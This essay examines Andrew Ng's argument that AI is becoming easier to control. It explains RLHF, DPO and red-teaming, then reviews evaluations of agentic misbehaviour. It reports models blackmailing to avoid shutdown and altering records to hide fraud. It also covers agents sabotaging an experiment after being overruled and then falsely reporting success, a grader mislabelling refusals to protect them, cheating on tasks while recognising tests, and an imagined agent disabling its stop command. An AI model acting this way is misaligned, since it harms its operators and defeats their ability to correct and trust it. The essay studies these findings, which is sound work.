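# Andrew Ng's claim that AI is becoming easier to control

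## What Andrew Ng argues about controlling AI

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded the online course company Coursera and Google Brain, the team that led Google's move into modern AI. He was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and some eight million people have taken his AI courses. Since 2023 he has argued that people are getting better at controlling AI, and that the fear of AI escaping human control and wiping out humanity is misplaced. He relies on the progress of chatbots between 2022 and 2023, when developers trained them on human ratings and they became much less likely to produce toxic or dangerous output. Critics can accept most of that record and still dispute his conclusion.

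The dispute depends on what three terms mean. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. *Steering* means changing what a model does, through training or instructions. *Controllability* is how reliably people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, including when it would otherwise do something they don't want, which is when they most need control.

Someone who says that AI is under control may mean only that a model's ordinary answers are harmless. They may instead mean that people can change its behavior with new training or instructions, or that people can still correct it while it is working toward an outcome its operators don't want. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

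Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions with tools over many steps, to tidy its customer database. The agent is polite, refuses dangerous requests, and changes its file format or tone whenever someone asks. Halfway through, an engineer sees it deleting records that the company needs and sends a stop command. But the agent has already disabled the process that delivers stop commands, because stopping would leave the job unfinished. The agent's answers were harmless and the staff could steer it, but they could not correct it once they disagreed with what it was doing.

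### How the argument took shape

Ng held his conclusion before he had this argument for it. Stanford's business school reported his view that AI would not someday control the human race in 2017 (Stanford GSB, 2017). That was more than five years before the chatbots he now relies on for his argument.

In April 2023, Ng responded to an open letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. About 34,000 people eventually signed it. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng included "humanity losing control of runaway AI" among the unlikely scenarios of "AI doomsayers". He wrote that a pause would be unworkable unless governments stepped in, and that six months would make little difference on a "decades-long journey" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do any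 intellectual task a person can. He gave no technical reason why loss of control was unlikely.

In his October 2023 TED AI talk, *AI Isn't the Problem — It's the Solution*, Ng explained reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, because he thought AI would seem less scary to people who understood it. He used RLHF to show how engineers reduce prejudice in a model that tends to choose "man" when asked to fill the blank in "The 'blank' was a CEO". He did not use it to address whether AI might kill everyone. On that question, he said that the worried researchers he had consulted could give him only vague accounts of how it would happen, and he pointed to humanity's experience with corporations, nation states and airplanes. His overall position on AI was that "we are learning to better control it and are making it safer every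 day."

Ng made nearly the same case at Stanford later that month, in *The Near Future of AI* (2023). He added that a year earlier it had been "super easy" to get a model to give detailed directions for things it should not, while with newer models it was "still sometimes possible". At about the same time, in *Andrew Ng In Conversation with Toby Walsh* at the University of New South Wales, he said that getting a bad answer took "many more tries than it used to six months ago". This is an experienced user's impression, and he gave no counts.

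In December 2023, Ng first cited the good behaviour of present models as a reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction. He did so in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, for a session on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". He discussed an old thought experiment in which people ask an AI to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that the best way is to wipe out humans. He replied that advanced systems were already smart enough to know that people do not want this. A week later he made the argument most fully in a letter to his readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), which also described how he tried and failed to get GPT-4 to start a nuclear war with a pretend launch function.

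### The argument in premises

Ng has not set the argument out in numbered steps. Assembled from the talk, the statement and the December letter, it runs as follows.

1. RLHF and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults) have sharply cut accidental harm, meaning harm that neither user nor developer intended.
2. Models now know that the default is to obey the law and avoid doing harm.
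3. Control keeps improving as the technology does.
4. A technology can be safe without anyone having complete control of it.

Therefore, extinction through loss of control is vanishingly unlikely.

Citing the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Ng argues that models tuned with RLHF "and related techniques" are already very good at avoiding accidental harm. He adds in the December letter that an "innocent user" might have encountered toxic output or dangerous instructions a year earlier but now rarely would. He compares this to content moderation on the internet, which works well but is not perfect. He discusses red-teaming less than RLHF, and mostly as a way of checking models, as when he describes his GPT-4 experiment as a form of red-teaming.

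In a postscript to the same letter, Ng writes that RLHF "aligns LLMs with human preferences", which he explains as learning a function that mimics people's ratings and then tuning the model to score well on it. This is a way to steer the model, and apparently a very effective one. It is a separate question whether RLHF also gives a model the aims its developers intended in situations that no rater scored, and the broader sense of "alignment" makes that question easy to overlook.

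The premise about the law is strongest against the carbon-emissions story. The story assumes a machine that is intelligent enough to exterminate humanity but can't recognize that nobody asked for this. Language models don't seem to be like that. They learn the unstated conditions on a request from the enormous amount of human writing they train on, and a model that interprets "reduce emissions" as a person would doesn't need a separate rule against killing everyone.

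Ng words the premise in two ways, however. In the Senate statement, the systems know "that the default is that we want it to obey laws", while in the letter they know that obeying the law is "their default mode of operation". The first wording concerns what a model knows about people's wishes, whereas the second concerns how the model behaves. People can know that an act is illegal and still do it, so the argument holds only if the knowledge governs the model's behaviour, even when obeying the law means failing at the task.

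Ng's claim that control will keep improving is a projection. In the TED AI talk he calls AI's flaws "engineering problems to be solved" and expects each round of fixes to lead to the next. He also expects engineers to have a long time to make them. He told Walsh that AGI was probably decades away, and in August 2026 he said people would keep their advantage in understanding the context of their own work for "many decades." Ng does not tie this timetable to his confidence about control, but it would allow many rounds of failure and repair. To share his confidence, someone who expects much stronger systems within a few years has to believe that the repairs will come faster or that fewer will be needed.

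Ng's last premise is that control can be good enough without being perfect. He needs this premise because he grants that present methods are imperfect. He supports it with the example of airplanes, which no one can fully control even now because of winds and pilots' mistakes.

How much Ng's premises need to show depends on which conclusion he is defending. In the letter, he says the chance that AI "might wipe us out accidentally" while pursuing "an innocent but poorly specified goal" seems vanishingly small. In the Senate statement, he also covers a system that deliberately picks such a goal, and he puts the risk at one in ten million over a century. Evidence about harmless answers and successful steering bears fairly directly on the narrower conclusion in the letter. The wider conclusion depends on whether people could still correct a system already set on its own course, like the database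 agent. Of the four premises, only the projection that control will keep improving addresses that case, and it assumes that correctability will improve along with everything else.

### What Ng concedes

Ng's position is more qualified than his headlines suggest. He said in the TED AI talk that today's solutions "aren't likely to be permanent", and he listed fatal self-driving car crashes, an automated trading algorithm that crashed the stock market in 2010, and unfair sentencing decisions as cases of AI running amok. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), his Halloween letter to readers, he wrote that much work remained to make AI "safer and more responsible".

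He also admits that he cannot prove that superintelligence, AI that exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, would be harmless, but he does not think this weakens his case much. In the Halloween letter he says that he also cannot prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. The comparison is fair if the people who worry about AI can say only that "it could happen", which is how he sums up what they told him. It is much less fair once someone describes a specific way control could fail and shows parts of it happening in a laboratory.

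Ng's most practical concession is about deliberate misuse, which he names in the December letter as the main doomsday risk that "deserves more study", with bioweapons as his example. He had seen no evidence that AI would make such an attack much faster overall. He points out that if a tool speeds up a step that takes a tenth of the effort, at least nine tenths of the effort remains. Still, he would consider removing hard-to-get knowledge from training data if models turned out to expose it, and he favours stricter customer screening by companies that manufacture organisms. In the Senate statement he also worries about unequal defences, such as a hostile state using advanced AI against a regional bank. He describes his own extinction estimate there as a hypothetical exercise with "debatable assumptions", and asks Congress to fund government agencies to produce a proper estimate.

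Ng argues that some AI companies play up the danger to attract investors and burden open-source competitors with regulation, a case he makes most fully in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024). He wants governments to regulate applications such as medical devices, not the underlying technology, though in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) he accepted a White House order on the most advanced models as "a reasonable compromise".

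### The record since 2023

In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, from early 2024, Ng complained that businesses and individuals had persuaded the public that AI was "impossible to control", and he still suggested forwarding the TED AI talk to anyone who was worried. After that, he shifted his emphasis to the motives of the people giving the warnings and the harm that the warnings do.

He came closest to the old argument in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* (2025), where he finally discussed evidence about correctability. The AI company Anthropic had run an experiment in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail when facing shutdown. Ng objected that this happened "only because skilled researchers engineered it to happen", after a lot of determined work, and that news coverage had left people with a wildly exaggerated idea of how often AI schemes. His objection gives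 a reason to think such behaviour is rare in ordinary use, but it leaves open what a model would do if the same situation arose there.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), Ng wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, "even if I deeply disagree with their position". That August he shared a stage in Las Vegas with Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer he considers a friend. Buntz reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (2026) that Hinton pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping the sandboxes, or sealed test environments, of prominent AI companies. Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but objected to the story that AI is "becoming a separate species that could take over the world".

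On 8 September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times, in *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), named the researcher as Jacob Coxon and reported that the complaint was about a reckless rush to build self-improving superintelligent models. Such resignations had happened before, but this time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important staff members still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

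Ng responded on Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). He also said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Constantin notes that her outlet's own reporting had found imitation rather than coordination in the posts that followed the resignation. Even if the industry were campaigning to influence regulation, that would not settle whether the people still working at Anthropic were right about the danger.

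Ng's explicit argument from human feedback dates from 2023, as does the evidence behind it. The models he had in mind mostly answered questions. When he spoke to Walsh that year, he was excited about agents as a research topic, but said of the demonstrations then going around that "none of it actually works". Buntz writes that by the time of the Las Vegas event, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published incident reports on how their most advanced models had occasionally escaped the companies' control.

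## How human feedback and red-teaming make language models safer

Ng's first premise is that RLHF and red-teaming have sharply reduced accidental harm. This is largely true for chatbots. The way these methods work explains why, and also why the protection is never complete and helps innocent users much more than it stops people determined to misuse the model.

### From ratings to a tuned model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in human writing, so it absorbs people's prejudices along with their knowledge. That is why it tends to fill the blank in Ng's sentence "The ___ was a CEO" with "man". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses four steps to change how likely the model is to choose each word.

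1. Developers have the model answer a large number of prompts and collect the answers. For Ng's sentence these might include "man", "woman" and "airplane".
2. People rate the answers. "Man" and "woman" score well. "Airplane" scores badly because it makes no sense, and so does anything containing a slur.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Human ratings are expensive, whereas a reward model can cheaply score any number of answers that nobody has read.
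4. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In his TED AI talk Ng has people give each answer a score. In practice developers usually ask which of two answers is better, as he explains in a later letter, *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

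P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a two-point gap gives about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

The last step then looks for the language model that maximizes

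expected reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones people rated, and a language model trained to maximize reward without this penalty can end up giving the same few high-scoring answers to every prompt.

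This trade-off has an exact solution. If π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer, the best tuned model gives it with probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. In other words, tuning reweights the answers the model could already give.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some question 10% of the time and a safe answer the other 90%. The reward model scores the harmful answer −1 and the safe one +1, and β is 0.5. The harmful answer then has a weight of 0.10 × e^(−2), or about 0.0135, and the safe answer 0.90 × e^2, or about 6.65. The harmful answer's share falls from 10% to about 0.2%.

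A gap of only two points in reward cuts the harmful share from one answer in ten to about one in 490. But the share can't reach zero, because an exponential is always positive, so the tuned model can still give any answer that the original model could. Halving β would cut the share to about one in 27,000, but it would also let the model move further from the answers on which the reward model is reliable.

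A user who asks the question once will almost certainly get the safe answer. Someone who asks it 500 times has a 64% chance of getting the harmful one at least once, and can also look for questions on which the original model did worse. This fits Ng's impression in 2023 that bad answers had become harder to get.

The example also assumes that the reward model is right. If it swapped the two scores, the same tuning would raise the harmful share from 10% to 86%. Real errors are usually subtler. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call people's approval "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour". In one of their examples, a chatbot praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. People like praise, so training on their ratings can produce flattery. Approval is an even worse proxy when raters can't tell a good answer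 from a bad one.

### The early results

The method became standard after OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

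The results on harm were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction the two were about equally toxic, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Human feedback had made the model easier to steer in whichever direction the user wanted, but had not yet made it harmless by default.

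InstructGPT also did not significantly improve on GPT-3 on Winogender, one of the tests that Ouyang and colleagues ran, although Ng says in the TED AI talk that RLHF "significantly reduces bias based on gender, race or religion". Winogender measures whether a model associates occupations with one gender, which is almost exactly what Ng's CEO sentence illustrates. His sentence is a good way to explain RLHF, but the best-known early application of RLHF didn't deliver that benefit. This kind of training can be expected to remove a fault only if raters see it and mark it down, and InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

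Much had changed by the following year, when Ng was forming his view. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of that name, reports that the share of toxic outputs from the largest version fell from 24.6% to 0.01% after tuning. Meta and OpenAI used different tests, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, Meta's result is close to what Ng describes, a model an ordinary person could use for a long time without encountering anything vile.

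### Finding the failures to train on

People who rate ordinary conversations will hardly ever see a failure that occurs once in ten thousand conversations, so the reward model learns little about it. Red-teaming fills this gap by paying people to look for such failures.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make an AI assistant say harmful things in conversation. At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chance of catching a failure. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to tune new language models, which the crowdworkers then attacked.

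Among models trained with RLHF, the larger ones were harder to provoke into harmful responses, up to the largest at 52 billion parameters. Plain models and models that were only instructed to behave well showed no such trend. The result is encouraging for Ng's view because, at least over that range of sizes, larger models benefited more from RLHF.

Meta repeated the cycle over several months with more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud. *Llama 2* reports that successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the attacks that had worked on the previous one.

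Both teams found that safety training can also make a model less useful. A model can avoid harm by refusing to help, and the most attack-resistant system that Ganguli and colleagues tested was harmless largely because it was evasive. Meta's model sometimes refused harmless requests that contained alarming words. The researchers tested for this with prompts such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

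A more serious limitation is that red-teaming can fix only the failures that red-teamers find. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and call the result a "cat and mouse" game between developers and attackers. They add that even a perfect training signal would not guarantee good behaviour in situations unlike those in training. The 90% figure covers attacks that Meta already knew of, and is weak evidence about attacks that nobody had tried.

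### The essay Ng relies on

Ng supports his claim about accidental harm with *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar. They use "model alignment" for techniques that change the model itself, chiefly RLHF, and argue that these techniques have largely solved the problem of chatbots producing toxic text for unsuspecting users. In their account, GPT-3 was already capable enough for much of what people now do with ChatGPT, such as writing homework essays, but its tendency to repeat offensive stereotypes kept it from the general public until RLHF removed that obstacle. People could still trick a chatbot into misbehaving, but they had to do it on purpose.

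They consider model alignment pointless against anyone with programming skills or a small budget, because such a person can train the safeguards out of an open model or pay someone else to do it. Alignment is still useful against casual mischief, alongside other defences such as monitoring by the company that runs the product. *AI safety is not a model property*, another essay on the same site, also grants that red-teaming and aligning models are useful but holds that safety has to be much broader than the model. Resistance to misuse has since improved unevenly. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government reported that its testers needed hours instead of minutes to get round a newer model's safeguards, though they could still get round those of every system they tested. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the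 research group FAR.AI found that two of four leading models withstood its tests, while the safeguards of the other two could each be broken for under $300.

None of this contradicts Ng's first premise, which is only about accidents. In his Senate statement, he explicitly excludes "malicious, expert adversary directed harms." The essay agrees with nearly everything he says about the innocent user in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*.

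In his Senate statement, Ng cites the essay by Narayanan and colleagues to support the first step of his extinction estimate, which puts the chance that a leading AI system "either deliberately or accidentally picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity" at less than one in a thousand. But the accidents that Narayanan and colleagues regard as largely solved are slurs and insults. They think a narrowly technical approach is probably not enough for the more serious accidents that autonomous agents might cause. On catastrophic risks, they write that without fundamental breakthroughs it is "best not to put any stock in model alignment."

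In a footnote, they also argue that there is no reason to expect a rogue AI to be more capable than malicious people using AI, and that society will have to prepare for those people first. A reader could finish the essay as calm about extinction as Ng is, but that calm would depend on defences outside the model, such as more secure software, rather than on people's ability to control the model.

In their essay, Narayanan and colleagues accept Ng's comparison with content moderation for a plain chatbot, where a single failure usually does little damage. For a model with access to someone's email and documents, they prefer a comparison with software security, where one failure can be irreversible. At the worked example's failure rate of 0.2%, or one in 490, rude replies from a chatbot are a nuisance, but a company could not use an agent unsupervised if it wrongly deleted a customer database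 that often.

### How training has changed since 2023

When Ng made his argument, developers mainly used RLHF to turn a raw language model into a product. It is now one of several methods they use.

AI systems now write much of the feedback. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes an early example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a model judges and revises answers according to them. This requires far fewer human ratings. People still decide what counts as a good answer by writing the general principles, but a model applies them to cases that nobody has looked at.

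Another change, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best tuned model also works backwards. If tuning makes an answer more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward, then the change in an answer's probability reveals the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

In the worked example, the harmful answer's probability fell from 10% to 0.2%, which gives about −1.95 before the constant, and the safe answer's probability rose from 90% to 99.8%, which gives about +0.05. The gap is two points, the same as in the original rewards. The preference formula depends only on this gap, so the constant drops out because it is the same for both answers. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on the raters' choices.

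Ng wrote in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* that he felt like giving the direct preference optimization (DPO) paper a standing ovation, and he took the replacement of such a basic component as a sign that much innovation lay ahead. DPO is a good example of the steady engineering progress he expects. It made training on preferences simpler and cheaper, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, credits with opening up the field to many more researchers. But DPO aims at the same target as RLHF, so it inherits any flaws in the raters' judgments.

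The change that matters most for Ng's argument is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the result becomes the reward. Lambert dates the excitement about reinforcement learning methods to 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Ng describes this later stage as a way to make models more respectful and helpful, but it now also makes them much more capable, particularly at mathematics and programming.

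An automatic grader, such as a set of pass-or-fail software tests, checks only what its designers thought to check, so a model can sometimes pass without doing the intended task. This is known as reward hacking. A human rater might notice a problem that nobody had anticipated.

According to Bengio and colleagues, human feedback is still the main way to make models helpful and harmless, so the evidence for Ng's first premise still applies to the tone and content of a chatbot's answers. It applies less well to an agent doing a long programming job, because the agent learned much of how to do the job from training in which no person judged which of two answers was better.

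## Whether AI models are becoming easier to control

Part of Ng's evidence that models obey the law and avoid harm by default is a test he ran on GPT-4. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, he describes giving the model a function, a command it could decide to use, that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He then asked it to reduce CO2 emissions and mentioned that humans are their biggest cause. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

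This counts against the old carbon-emissions story. GPT-4 had the drastic option and a broad hint to use it, but it still kept within a limit that nobody had stated.

The test shows much less about control. Ng tried one model, informally, and didn't say how many attempts he made. Even 100 attempts without a nuclear war would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with GPT-4 starting one up to 3% of the time. GPT-4 may also have recognized that it was being tested, since real climate projects rarely involve nuclear weapons. Most importantly, the test didn't put GPT-4 in conflict with the people in charge of it. Ng didn't want a nuclear war, and GPT-4 had plenty of harmless ways to do what he asked.

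Ng also made a forecast based on his experience. In *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*, Thubron quotes him as writing on X that "as AI safety research progresses, the tech will become even safer." To check this forecast, we need results from successive models, including cases where a model's goal conflicts with its operators' wishes.

### When a model and its operators disagree

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) created such conflicts by placing models from several developers as agents in fictional settings where a model could achieve its goal or avoid replacement only by doing something harmful. One was the shutdown scenario in which Claude resorted to blackmail.

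The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, quotes the results in a memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Models from every developer resorted to acts like blackmail or leaking secrets in at least some cases. Most were willing to cause a death when they faced replacement and an executive's plans conflicted with their goal. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate among the company's models, at 96%.

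Ng is right that researchers engineered this behaviour. They deliberately closed off the harmless options, so the 96% blackmail rate does not show how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Still, Claude Opus 4 presumably knew that blackmail is illegal, and in this scenario that knowledge did not govern its behaviour, as Ng's second premise requires it to.

Later results favour Ng's claim. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the same test, with no blackmail. The company also worked out why the earlier models had failed. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was RLHF on chat conversations without tool use. This had been enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over to agents.

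Some remedies worked much better than others. When Anthropic trained a model on well-behaved responses to scenarios very like the test, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When those responses also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3%. The company got the same improvement from a dataset about 28 times smaller, in which users faced the dilemmas and the model only advised them. That result is encouraging because the training was so unlike the test.

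*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, reports that training on near-copies of a test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits, so the remaining misbehaviour became harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic concedes that its audits still cannot rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

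### New conflicts, newer models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for new failures by running models from six developers through new simulations, 20 times per model in each simulation.

In one simulation, a startup founder who is closing the company asks an agent to tidy the company's records, which show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent altered records in a way that could hide evidence. In another simulation, a project leader at an AI company overrules an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent then interfered with the experiment.

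| Model | Altered the founder's records | Interfered with the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The fraud results test Ng's claim about the law almost directly, and they depend heavily on the model. Most of the time, agents that interfered with the experiment told the team what they had done. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hid what it had done in 11 of its 19 interventions, for example by replacing the experiment's key data with zeros and then reporting a successful run.

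In his second premise, Ng treats obeying and avoiding harm as the same tendency, but they can conflict. Grok 4.3 rarely defied the researchers and nearly always helped the founder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the founder's records, but it overrode the researchers in more than half its runs. A model that refuses to do wrong may be better to work with but harder to correct when its judgment is mistaken.

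Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to grade records of another model's behaviour. In each record, that model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train the refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When told the label would have the opposite effect, it did so 3% of the time. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the errors, though some Claude models then often declined to answer. Developers increasingly use AI graders to train and monitor other models, so a grader that mislabels behaviour to protect values it favours weakens one of their ways of correcting those models.

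These figures are not a fair comparison of the models. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by refining them against particular models, and they chose records for the grading experiment that touched on values Claude models often defend. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank the models reliably.

### Models that recognize a test

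In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. This is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves. Gemini hid its interference at about the same rate in those 12 runs as in the other eight, but so few runs are only weak evidence about whether evaluation awareness affected its behavior.

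*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examines training meant to stop covert misbehaviour. MIRI emphasizes its finding that models can recognize a test and behave innocently to pass it when they would otherwise have failed. This makes any comparison of misbehaviour rates before and after training hard to interpret.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and otherwise misbehaves at some rate m. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, then

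measured rate = (1 − a) × m

Suppose that before training, a model recognizes 20% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real. Researchers would then measure misbehavior in 8% of tests. After training, they measure 0.5%. The model may still recognize 20% of tests and now misbehave in only about 0.6% of the cases it takes to be real. Or it may still misbehave in 10% of those cases but now recognize 95% of tests. Both would produce the same measurement, but only the first would mean that the model behaves better in real use.

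Anthropic's perfect scores are open to the same doubt. Kutasov and colleagues note that the models in their experiments were trained on text written before the blackmail scenario was published, so those models could not have read about it. Later models might have, so the experimental fall from 22% to 3% is better evidence of a real change than a later model's perfect score, although the models in the experiments could still have guessed that they were being tested.

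### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Reward hacking, or passing a task's check without doing the task, turns up in routine work, unlike the contrived blackmail scenarios. It is a useful test of whether models pursue what people intend, but it is hard to measure. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot the cheating, and both can be unreliable.

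In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of what counts as cheating: an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

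Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These comparisons fit Ng's forecast, but the margins of error are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

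xAI's Grok 4.7, however, cheated in 50.9% of runs. The gap between 0.8% and 50.9% suggests that developers can now make cheating rare, but that some have not done so. The claim that "People are getting better at controlling AI" therefore describes what the most successful developers can do on this test much better than it describes all the models on the market.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less sign of progress. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tasks in which models had to find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, across 475 runs each. Across developers, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat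 more or less, and it attributes much of the variation to how companies train them. This suggests that greater capability alone makes models neither easier nor harder to control.

When AISI also asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning too. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own evaluations of the Astra model it introduced in September found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. A later Astra model has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. A developer can thus reduce how often a model misbehaves but lose some ability to notice the misbehaviour that remains.

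Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the published assessments are too favorable. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. On very hard tasks, they often cheat without making this clear. He suspects that training rewards them for appearing to succeed, especially where graders have trouble checking the work. If so, some of the apparent progress could be models getting better at appearing to succeed.

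His evidence is mostly his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, often on unusually difficult projects that ran without supervision, and he says ordinary programming would go better. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal, and he gave about a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year. But he expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. Gray Swan's low rates for newer models are consistent with that forecast, because in its scenarios testers can tell whether an agent cheated.

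### How far the repairs reach

Ng is optimistic partly because he expects engineers to keep fixing faults as they find them, and AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose ways to train small open models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each agent trained a model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, repeating this for up to two days.

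The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favored the agents, since the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Still, each agent cost only about $4 an hour, and Ng's argument depends on this kind of cheap, repeated engineering.

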